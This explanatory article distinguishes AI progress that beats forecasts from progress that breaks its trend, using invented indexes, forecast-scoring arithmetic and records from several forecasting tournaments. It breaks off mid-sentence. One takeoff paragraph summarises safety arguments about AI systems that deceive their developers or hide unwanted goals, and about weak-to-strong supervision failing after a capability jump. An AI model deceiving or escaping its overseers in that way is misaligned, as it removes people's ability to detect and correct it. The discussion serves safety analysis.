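# Faster-than-forecast AI progress versus discontinuous AI progress

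## Two different claims about fast AI progress

People who say that artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing "faster than expected" can mean two different things. They may mean that an AI system reached some result earlier than a forecaster had predicted, or that progress on some measure departed from its own earlier trend. The two claims often appear in the same sentence, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for the other.

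The two claims need different evidence. Checking whether progress was faster than forecast requires a prediction recorded in advance, with a measure, a date and a number. The forecast error is the gap between that number and the result. Checking whether progress was discontinuous requires earlier scores and a rule for extending them, rather than anyone's prediction. The simplest rule is trend extrapolation, which assumes only that the past rate of change continues.

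### One invented series, four outcomes

An imaginary index of AI ability has no maximum score. Its frontier score, the best that any AI system had reached by a given date, rose by 10 points a year, from 20 at the end of 2021 to 50 at the end of 2024. Extrapolating that trend gives 60 for the end of 2025. We can then compare cases that differ in whether the actual 2025 score is 60 or 85 and in what a forecaster predicted that January.

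| | Trend kept: the index reaches 60 | Trend broken: the index reaches 85 |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast beaten** | The forecaster wrote 52 | The forecaster wrote 60 |
| **Forecast met** | The forecaster wrote 60 | The forecaster wrote 85 |

All four cases are plausible. A forecaster might predict 52 because she expects the easy gains to run out, or because she never looked up the earlier scores. The index then rises by its usual 10 points to 60, which is 8 points above her forecast. If she forecasts 60 and the index reaches 60, there is nothing to explain. If she forecasts 60 and it reaches 85, perhaps one laboratory had a new training method that nobody outside it knew about. Someone inside that laboratory who had watched the method work could have correctly forecast 85, even though the index rose by 35 points that year after rising by 10 in each of the three years before.

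The arithmetic behind the table fits on one line. Write $y$ for the result, $f$ for the forecast and $\tau$ for the trend extrapolation:

$$y - f = (y - \tau) + (\tau - f)$$

The left side is the forecast error. On the right, $y-\tau$ is the measure's departure from its own trend, and $\tau-f$ is how far the forecast was below that trend. The forecaster who wrote 52 and saw 60 had an error of 0 + 8 = 8, all of it because her forecast was below the trend. The one who wrote 60 and saw 85 had an error of 25 + 0 = 25, all of it because the index departed from its trend. The insider's error was 25 − 25 = 0. The forecast error alone is therefore not enough to work out either term on the right.

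The claims coincide in one case: when a forecaster only extrapolates the trend, $f=\tau$, so any error in her forecast is also a departure from trend. Progress can also be slower than forecast but above trend. If an enthusiast had forecast 100, an index that reached 85 would have been 15 points below his forecast and 25 points above its trend.

### What "discontinuous" can mean

The word "discontinuous" is also used in several ways. Aryeh Englander tried to sort them out in *More on disambiguating "discontinuity"*, a June 2020 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. According to the summary in the Alignment Newsletter, Englander distinguishes a sharp break from the previous trendline, either in progress itself or in its rate, from progress that is simply fast, with or without a break. He also separates out the question of calendar time, which can be short or long at any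 rate of progress, depending on the distance left to cover. At 10 points a year, a gain of 5 points takes six months and a gain of 50 points takes five years.

A break from the trendline can take two forms, and separate terms help distinguish them. The table below shows several ways the invented index could continue.

| End of year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend continues | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
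| One-off jump | 40 | 50 | 85 | 95 | 105 |
| Slope change | 40 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 110 |
| Fast throughout | 70 | 95 | 120 | 145 | 170 |

From here on, "discontinuity" means only the one-off jump, an advance that puts a measure well above what its past trend implied for that date. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses the word this way and measures a jump by the years of past progress it equals. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate of progress, here from 10 points a year to 20, with or without a jump at the start. The bottom row shows fast progress with neither a discontinuity nor a slope change. It gains 25 points every year, so anyone could have predicted the later scores by extending the trend in the early ones.

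A single new result often cannot distinguish a jump from a slope change. In the slope-change row, the index is at 70 in 2025, but a one-off jump of 10 points would also have put it there. The difference shows only in 2026, when the index reaches 80 if the old rate has resumed and 90 if the rate has doubled. For two years the slope change looks less significant than the 35-point leap in the row above, but by 2027 it has produced the higher index.

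A dispute from November 2026 shows how the two claims get mixed together. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the AI company Anthropic's models had been improving at a faster rate than before, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). This is a claim about a change in slope. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi granted that someone looking only at public models could argue instead for a single step at one model, Mythos, with the rate otherwise unchanged. He thinks unreleased models show otherwise. He was surprised, though, by how many people the report had surprised, including METR's own staff. That remark is about forecasts, and it would hold whether the rate rose or there was a single step.

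*Continuous takeoff is a bad name* reasonably objects to this vocabulary because continuity in the mathematical sense has little to do with predictability. An S-shaped curve is continuous, but it is notoriously hard to extrapolate from data on only one side of its bend. A regular staircase is predictable after a few steps, even though each step is a discontinuity. The essay prefers to ask how far future AI progress will resemble past AI progress, and proposes the labels "historical" and "ahistorical" instead. The objection matters in practice because a frontier score always looks like a staircase. It stays flat until somebody releases a better system, then rises at once, so a step alone doesn't show that progress was discontinuous in the sense used here. A discontinuity in this sense is a step much larger than one would expect from the earlier steps and the gaps between them.

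### Takeoff, and why abruptness matters

Interest in these distinctions comes mostly from a debate about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. In a continuous takeoff, slightly weaker systems come before each new level of capability, however fast progress is. A hard takeoff is so abrupt that slightly weaker systems have little time to change the world before more capable ones arrive. People usually cite the researcher Paul Christiano for the continuous view and Eliezer Yudkowsky for the hard one.

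Other writers define these terms differently. Barnett (2020), in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, collected about a dozen definitions after finding that people who argued for "slow" or "fast" takeoff often meant something other than he had assumed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, classifies takeoffs by how long they last: minutes, hours or days for a fast one, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. Barnett's own definition of continuous takeoff requires progress to roughly match an extrapolation of the past, which is a stricter condition than the one above. If the rate of progress permanently doubled, AI would depart from its past trend and fail Barnett's test, but slightly weaker systems could still precede every stronger one.

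The two claims matter partly because they bear on how much time humanity would have to prepare. According to *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, Bostrom argues that a slow takeoff would be reasonably safe because humanity would have enough time to coordinate and to solve the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend for them.

Besides leaving less time, a jump skips the systems in between. The Alignment Newsletter, summarising Tom Sittler's article on how arguments for AI risk have shifted, says that without a discontinuity, people would presumably see weaker AI systems try to deceive them and fail, or fail to hide goals that their developers never wanted. Those failures would serve as warnings. If capabilities jump, the first system to attempt deception may already be good at it. The post *takes on takeoff* gives most weight to a related worry, that safety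 techniques which worked before the jump may stop working after it. For example, some proposed techniques use one AI system to supervise a slightly smarter one, which works only if the gap between them isn't large. The same post adds that a jump could leave little or no time between a first alarming incident and a catastrophe. AI Impacts also lists a political danger, that a large discontinuity makes it easier for one party to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

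Evidence against jumps is not automatically reassuring, because steep progress can leave little time to respond even without a jump. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider a case in which AI systems take over AI research and compress years of advances into months or less. They warn that this would leave less time to steer away from dangerous capabilities and for society to adapt to the rest. In the terms above, an intelligence explosion is an extreme slope change. AI Impacts classifies it the same way because each step in such a feedback loop would be only a little faster than the one before, but concedes that the outcome could look much like a discontinuity to humans.

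Gradual progress is not automatically safe, because people still have to act on the warnings. Victoria Krakovna argued in a 2020 post, summarised in the Alignment Newsletter, that the COVID-19 pandemic moved slowly enough for people to learn from experience, yet many countries wasted a month of warning. She doubted that a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one unless more competent institutions existed by then. Rohin Shah, who writes the newsletter, thought the comparison too pessimistic. He expected AI to pose fewer novel problems than the pandemic had and to allow more time for decisions. People may also get used to each small change as it comes.

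### The measures

A discontinuity is always in a particular measure. *takes on takeoff* notes that smooth growth in computing power or investment can produce a jump in accuracy on some task, and *Continuity Assumptions* makes the general point that progress can be continuous along one dimension but not along another. It therefore matters what each common measure records. Five of them are tests with a maximum score.

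| Measure | What the test asks for | What the score means |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Final answers to problems from high-school mathematics competitions | Percentage correct |
| MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) | Multiple-choice answers in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine | Percentage correct; blind guessing among the four options earns about 25% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | Written proofs for six new problems, at a yearly contest for secondary-school students | Up to 7 points a problem, 42 in all; the medal thresholds vary from year to year |
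| FrontierMath | Answers to original problems by mathematicians, in tiers that run up to research level | Percentage solved, within a tier or across several |
| ARC-AGI | The hidden rule behind a few example puzzles, applied to a new one; the third version uses interactive, game-like environments | Percentage, separately for each version |

Unlike the other entries in the table, the IMO has new problems each year. That makes it a good subject for bets, but its results are hard to fit to a trend line because one year's problems may be harder than another's. The versions of ARC-AGI are separate tests, so a lower top score on a newer version does not mean that AI systems got worse.

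METR's time horizon has no top mark in principle. METR had AI models attempt a large suite of tasks that people had also completed, and scored each task's difficulty by how long the human testers took, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The horizon is the length of task, in that human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, generally 50% or 80%. METR's original method fitted a curve of this form for each model:

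$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a skilled human time $t$, and $\beta$ determines how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. At $t=h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. Solving for $p=0.8$ gives an 80% horizon of $h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$, which is always shorter than the 50% horizon. With $\beta=1$, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours.

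This measure is often misread. A horizon of eight hours does not mean that the model works for eight hours or that it can do whatever an employee does in a day. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that tests which a machine can mark as pass or fail favour cut-and-dried tasks over the messiness of real work, though he credits METR with seeing the problem and working on it. METR's update of November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Its title also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Changing the task suite can change a model's horizon even when the model stays the same, so a trend line should join only values from comparable suites.

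Trends in the horizon are also multiplicative, so progress is on trend when the doubling time stays constant. If the horizon goes from one hour to two to four at equal intervals, extrapolating the trend gives eight hours for the next interval. A reader who expected six, because the last gain was two hours, would mistake eight for an acceleration.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each AI system. Its statistical model jointly estimates each system's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, predicting high scores on benchmarks far below a system's capability and low scores on those far above it. Systems need not all have taken the same tests, provided the tests overlap enough to establish a common scale, and harder benchmarks can replace older ones as scores approach the maximum. The zero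 point and unit size are conventions, as with temperature in Celsius, so it is meaningful to say that capability rose by ten points in a year, but not that it rose by 10%.

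## Checking results against forecasts made in advance

A claim that AI moved faster than forecast depends on the quality of the forecast, so the first step in checking it is to find a forecast that somebody wrote down beforehand. Recollections are much weaker evidence. For example, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI progress, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told a US Senate hearing that the leap made by systems like ChatGPT had surprised him and many others. There is no reason to doubt him, but without a numerical forecast from beforehand, nobody can tell how large the surprise was.

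Comparing a result with a written forecast first requires reading the rules for resolving the question, which define which results count and on what date. The comparison should use the whole range of outcomes the forecaster thought possible, not just the middle of it. It also helps to know who the forecaster was. A contest that began in 2021 shows why all three matter.

### The Hypermind contest

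In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor whose research group had created the MATH benchmark, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best AI score on each benchmark as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, with $5,000 in prizes per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
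|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in short videos) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (classifying small images that an attacker has subtly altered) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The best-known forecasting miss was on the MATH benchmark. The highest score was 6.9% when the contest opened, and forecasters expected it to roughly double in a year. Instead, it rose sevenfold and passed 50% about three years earlier than the 2025 date they had forecast. Steinhardt had thought even the 2025 forecast surprisingly high.

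Progress on adversarial CIFAR-10, in the bottom row, was slower than the same forecasters expected, though retellings tend to leave this result out. The benchmark measures robustness, which is how well a classifier performs when someone is trying to fool it. The forecasters' two large errors were both about language models.

The MATH result also shows how much can depend on a resolution date. Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, scored the 50.3%, and Google published that result on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%. If the paper had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, and people might now cite this contest as an example of forecasters overestimating progress, even though AI itself would have been no different.

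The rules about what counts can matter just as much, because two people forecasting "MATH" may be predicting different quantities. By June 2023 the best eligible score on MATH was 69.6%. The paper that reported it also described a method that scored about 10 points higher, but used training data that the rules excluded. Soon afterwards another paper reported 84.3% for GPT-4 with a tool for running code. The question's designers had assumed that models would have no calculator, because many competition problems become far easier if a machine can try a thousand options. But at least one reader of the question's version on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, saw nothing in its text that excluded the higher score.

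Comparing a result with a forecast requires more than the median, which is the value the forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to exceed or fall below. Suppose two people both give a median of 12.7% for MATH, but one sees only one chance in 20 of a score above 20%, while the other sees one chance in 20 of a score above 60%. A result of 50.3% is 37.6 points above both medians, but only the first person was badly wrong, because the second had allowed for a score that high.

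According to Planned Obsolescence, the Hypermind forecasters considered it extremely unlikely that any model would pass 20% on MATH. They also gave very little chance to a score of 68% on MMLU. On the other two benchmarks, the results were towards the edges of their forecasts but within the range they took seriously.

Hypermind's software capped how wide a forecast could be, which explains part of the miss. Eli Lifland, a participant with a good forecasting record, thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that without the cap his 90% interval would have included the MMLU result. He didn't think it would have included the MATH result. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, to predict MATH scores for 2026 using software without the cap. The June 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their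 forecast for 2026, so the cap can't explain the whole miss.

The typical AI researcher would probably have underestimated progress on MATH by more than Hypermind's forecasters, who were professional generalists. Steinhardt, an AI researcher, had expected less progress than they did, and he believed he was more bullish than most of his colleagues. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. This is still an inference, because typical researchers hadn't recorded any forecasts.

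### Scoring a forecast that gives probabilities

In what follows, $F(x)$ is the probability that a forecaster gave to a result of $x$ or lower. If the actual result is $y$, then $F(y)$ is its percentile in her forecast. On a measure where higher scores mean more progress, a value near 1 means progress was much faster than she expected, and a value near 0 means it was much slower.

A single result is weak evidence about a forecaster, because even someone whose probabilities are exactly right will see a result above her 95th percentile on average once in every 20 questions. Over many questions, the percentiles where results fall in her forecasts should spread evenly between 0 and 100. If they bunch near 100, she has been underestimating progress, and if they bunch at both ends, her ranges are too narrow. A cruder check is to count how often her 80% intervals contain the result, which should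 be about 80% of the time.

Passing this test isn't enough, because a forecaster can pass it by being vague. Scoring rules reward her for being specific as well. For a yes-or-no question the most common one is the Brier score,

$$B = (p - o)^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability she gave to "yes" and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, saying 50% every time scores 0.25, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1. The main alternative is the log score, $\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability she gave to whatever actually happened. Higher is better here, and the best possible score is 0. Both rules are "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she really believes.

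The Brier score and the log score differ most on events that forecasters thought very unlikely. In 2022 a group of superforecasters, generalist forecasters with strong measured track records, gave a 2.3% chance to an outcome that occurred in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A group of domain experts gave it 8.6%. The Brier scores are 0.95 and 0.84, which look almost equally bad. The log scores are −3.8 and −2.5, which are much further apart because the log score depends on the ratio between the probabilities, and the experts' probability was nearly four times higher.

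For a forecast of a number rather than an event, the log score uses $f(y)$, the probability density the forecaster gave to the result $y$. A convenient form is $\log(f(y)/u)$, where $u$ is the density of a forecast spread evenly over the whole permitted range. A positive score means the forecaster did better than that even forecast.

All these methods need questions with clear-cut answers. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) warns that tournament questions are necessarily narrow, and that their well-defined terms leave out the messiness of real situations. The need for clear-cut answers is one reason so much of the record on AI forecasting is about benchmarks.

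### Experts, superforecasters and crowds after 2022

In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the MATH and MMLU scores on 30 June 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, slightly below his median, and the MMLU result at the 66th, slightly above it. Both were well within the range he expected. The crowd on Metaculus did about as well or a little better.

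The Hypermind forecasters had an extra month and did worse. The MATH result fell within their range, but the MMLU result was far outside it for the second year running. At one point their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing models would give 74.2%. GPT-4 then scored 86.4%. The same score was a shock relative to Hypermind's forecast but ordinary relative to Steinhardt's.

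Steinhardt reviewed his reasons as well as his numbers, which few forecasters do. He had correctly named most of the sources of improvement on MATH, but had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. He was cautious about generalizing from the better results to all experts, because the people who publish forecasts may be the most likely to be right. Also, the "expert forecasts" he had in mind from the year before were mostly hallway conversations, made without the effort that goes into a formal prediction.

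The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a larger comparison. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts and rewarded them for accuracy and for persuading each other. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the near-term questions had resolved by mid-2025. A companion post, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, lists the probabilities that each group had given to four AI outcomes that occurred.

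| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but not equally. Events that experts give a 25% chance should happen a quarter of the time, so no single row except the last is strong evidence against their forecasts. All four happening looks worse, but these aren't independent tests. All four depended heavily on how fast language models improved, so a person who was wrong about that would probably miss on all of them.

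Minerva affected this tournament too. In the first round, superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the MATH score would pass 55% by 2024, and Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time they were answering. The experts' forecasts in that round may have been higher partly because they had heard about Minerva sooner. By the final round, the experts' median forecast for 2024 was 80%.

Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple trend extrapolation. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines removed about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the median forecast was 320,000 tonnes among superforecasters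 and 600,000 among experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

Expert surveys also suggest that errors vary by field. Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers in 2016 and again in mid-2022 when AI would reach various milestones. Planned Obsolescence reports that the 2016 answers were reasonably well calibrated overall, but that progress was slower than the researchers expected in games and robotics, and faster in language, including programming. The 2022 answers proved less accurate, as within months ChatGPT and GPT-4 could write a high-school history essay and do other things the researchers had thought were years away.

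Open Philanthropy (2023), a grantmaker, analyzed a Metaculus tournament whose questions it had commissioned, and the results are the clearest evidence that a forecaster can be too pessimistic and too optimistic at once. Of 111 questions about AI progress, 69 had resolved. Open Philanthropy calculated the percentile at which each result fell in Metaculus's combined forecast, reversing the scale for measures on which lower numbers meant faster progress, and tested whether the percentiles were spread evenly. Overall, they were consistent with an even spread, so there was no sign of bias.

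Splitting the questions by type showed that Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. It may also have slightly overestimated economic indicators. These errors roughly cancelled out across all the questions. When the forecasts were too optimistic, the result was more often below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th.

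The analysis gives reasons to doubt that AI was getting better at tests faster than it was gaining attention or economic weight, though the results could be read that way. Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and counts of new papers over six months may depend largely on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, or very soon after.

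The forecasts weren't especially good, either. Their average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus, and about 70% of them beat a forecast that spread probability evenly over the range. A stronger criticism is that Metaculus's yes-or-no forecasts about AI are close to chance. Metaculus says this is true only for a small subset of the questions or under questionable assumptions, and its own analysis of all its AI questions found that its forecasts robustly beat naive baselines.

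### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2024, after several years of surprises, some people who follow AI closely had adjusted their expectations. Around then, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict where AI would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI later compared the median answers with the results.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
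| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning engineering; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (tasks from professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real problems in open-source Python code) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, in dollars | 4.7 billion | 16 billion | 30.4 billion |
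| Share of Americans calling computers or technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Scores on RE-Bench and FrontierMath came out almost exactly at the median forecast, so forecasters had anticipated even FrontierMath's rise from 2% to 41% in about a year. Cybench was the only benchmark on which their forecasts were much too low. Some forecasters had not extended the existing trend, and others had assumed that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability.

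The close match on FrontierMath is partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and reported that it scored about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and by Epoch AI's account the median among later respondents was about 10% too high. These errors partly offset each other in the combined figure. The scores also aren't fully comparable, because OpenAI ran the test that produced the 24% and Epoch AI ran the one used to judge the forecasts. The highest score Epoch AI measured for o3 was 18.7%.

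Revenue was the largest miss. Some of the gap comes from an outdated starting point. The survey gave the three companies' combined revenue as 4.7 billion dollars, using an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but the true total at the end of the year was about 6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct starting figure gives 19.2 billion, but revenue grew nearly fivefold, to 30.4 billion.

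About a third of the respondents also chose to give 80% intervals. These contained the result 87% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, 77% on FrontierMath, 70% on Cybench and only 58% on revenue. The average over all seven measures is about 77%, close to the intended 80%. That is far better than the Hypermind forecasters managed in 2022, although seven questions are too few to prove much.

Four further questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level in each of four areas during 2025. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for models acting autonomously, and OpenAI raised all three levels. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12, an average of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. OpenAI removed the fourth area, persuasion, from its framework, so that question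 never resolved. A company's own classification is a weak way to settle a forecast about what its models can do, because the company controls the categories.

AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through X and its own newsletter. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, typically five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Even this unusually bullish group's median forecast for revenue was too low by almost half. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 scored no better than those who expected them later.

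Another survey from late 2025 had less enthusiastic respondents, and its forecasts did much worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. In November and December 2025 the panel predicted the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the Institute published these forecasts in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. The 2026 question will therefore resolve at 33% or higher, whatever models score on later problem sets.

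The five-year forecast was reached almost immediately, but as a reader's comment under that post points out, the set had only 15 problems. At the time of the survey, the top four models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. The experts predicted about two for 2026, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The forecast was clearly too low, but each problem is worth nearly seven percentage points, so the size of the error is much less certain than its direction. Some panelists also expected more than the median, with the top quarter of superforecasters predicting at least 60% by 2030.

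### When the forecast is ahead of the results

Some forecasts have also overestimated AI progress. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated statements with a verdict on each, includes Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Neither happened, though a single miss at 60% is weak evidence of poor forecasting.

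*AI 2027* provides a better test because it contains so many numbers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published this detailed scenario in April 2025. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written early in 2026 by two of the scenario's own authors, estimates the pace of real progress relative to the scenario for each numerical prediction. For example, if progress that took six months in the scenario took eight in reality, the pace would be 0.75. Their overall estimate was about 0.65.

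The slowest benchmark was SWE-bench Verified. The scenario had it rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, so it made less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's valuation reached 500 billion dollars in October 2025, not in June as the scenario predicted. Its annualised revenue was about 20 billion dollars, slightly above the scenario's 18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical trajectory from the group's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group originally published, which contained an error. Most of the scenario's descriptive predictions held up, including that coding agents would be useful but unreliable.

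How to combine such different measures is a judgement call. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 65% by averaging over categories, because seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power and they didn't want those to dominate. Averaging over the individual predictions instead gives 75% of the scenario's pace, and taking their median gives 84%. All three methods show progress slower than the scenario's, but how much slower depends on the method.

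The next grading, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), put the pace higher, at roughly 70% to 90% in August. At least part of the increase came from dropping the old predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power, rather than from AI speeding up. The dropped benchmark predictions included the one with the very poor result, on SWE-bench Verified.

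One of the lowest grades was for "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up AI companies' own research and development. The result used to grade this forecast is itself an estimate. On the narrower question of how much AI speeds up coding, the evidence the three weighed in August ranged from a factor of 1.04 to 1.2 in a METR study, probably biased downwards, to an average of 4 in a survey of Anthropic's staff. They had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. The scenario therefore started from too high a level, and a calculation of pace counts that error as slow progress since then.

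*AI 2027* didn't match every author's central forecast. Its overall timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing, Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Lifland himself expected a superhuman AI coder in 2030, about three years later than in the scenario. Lifland and colleagues calculate that at 75% of the scenario's pace, a slightly weaker milestone would arrive in mid-2027: an AI coder so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than do without it. Progress at that pace would be slower than in *AI 2027* but much faster than Lifland had forecast, although he still thinks something like his later date is more likely.

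The claim that progress was "faster than forecast" is incomplete unless it specifies whose forecast and of what. In 2025, revenue grew much faster than the AI Digest respondents predicted and only slightly faster than *AI 2027* predicted, while both forecasts for SWE-bench Verified scores were too high.

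## Why a missed forecast says little about the shape of the curve

A result $y$ can far exceed a forecast $f$ without any jump in progress. The gap between them is the sum of two parts. The first, $y-\tau$, is how far the result departs from the trend extrapolation $\tau$, and only this part concerns the shape of the curve. The second, $\tau-f$, is how far below the trend the forecaster set her number, which anyone could have calculated on the day she made the forecast. A reader who hears only that a forecast was too low can't tell how much each part contributed to the gap.

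For a quantity that grows by doubling, such as METR's time horizon, ratios make more sense than differences. Taking logarithms to base 2 splits the error in the same way, with every part measured in doublings:

$$\log_2\frac{y}{f} = \log_2\frac{y}{\tau} + \log_2\frac{\tau}{f}$$

### A forecast of METR's time horizon

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public.

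About 8.4 months separate 20 April from the end of the year, so extrapolating from 1.5 hours gives the following.

| Assumed doubling time | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 hours |
| 4.2 months | 6.0 hours |
| 3.6 months | 7.5 hours |

The experts' median matches the top row almost exactly, though they may not have reached it that way. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives seven months as METR's older estimate of the doubling time and puts the more recent pace at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. That figure is for the 50% horizon, but METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%.

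Suppose the year ends with a record of 6 hours. That is 2.6 hours above the experts' median, or 0.8 of a doubling, and a journalist could fairly write that progress was much faster than experts predicted. But if the horizon had been doubling every 4.2 months before the survey, 6 hours is exactly on the recent trend, and the whole error comes from the experts forecasting below it.

With a seven-month trend, the same arithmetic attributes the whole error to the curve, so anyone using the decomposition still has to decide which stretch of the past to extrapolate. A forecast below the recent trend isn't necessarily careless, either. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning training makes up a sizable share of spending on computation. A panelist who agreed could have known the recent trend and still answered 3.4 hours.

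The starting date is also a problem. The record stood at 1.5 hours on 20 April, but the model that set it came out earlier. The update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows the last additions before the survey on 10 and 15 April, and METR typically needs at least a week or two to evaluate a model. If the record-holder came out two months before the survey, the extrapolation should start two months earlier, and a 4.2-month doubling time would give 8.3 hours for the end of the year. A result of 6 hours would then beat the experts' forecast but fall short of the trend.

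The starting date matters even more over short periods. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Counting from 20 April, a 4.2-month doubling time implies a horizon of only about 1.7 hours by 8 May, which puts Mythos nearly four months ahead of that trend. Counting from two months earlier, it implies 2.3 hours, which puts Mythos less than two months ahead. The remaining gap could be a small jump, or it could be the ordinary unevenness of a record that changes only when a new model appears.

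METR's tracker still had no newer entry in August. By then the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was only 18 minutes above the record, so it will probably be too low.

### How far a surprise should move a belief

People rarely have all three numbers in the equation. More often they know that forecasters were surprised and want to infer whether there was a jump. Bayes' theorem gives the size of that inference. Write $J$ for a jump and $S$ for a result above the forecasters' range:

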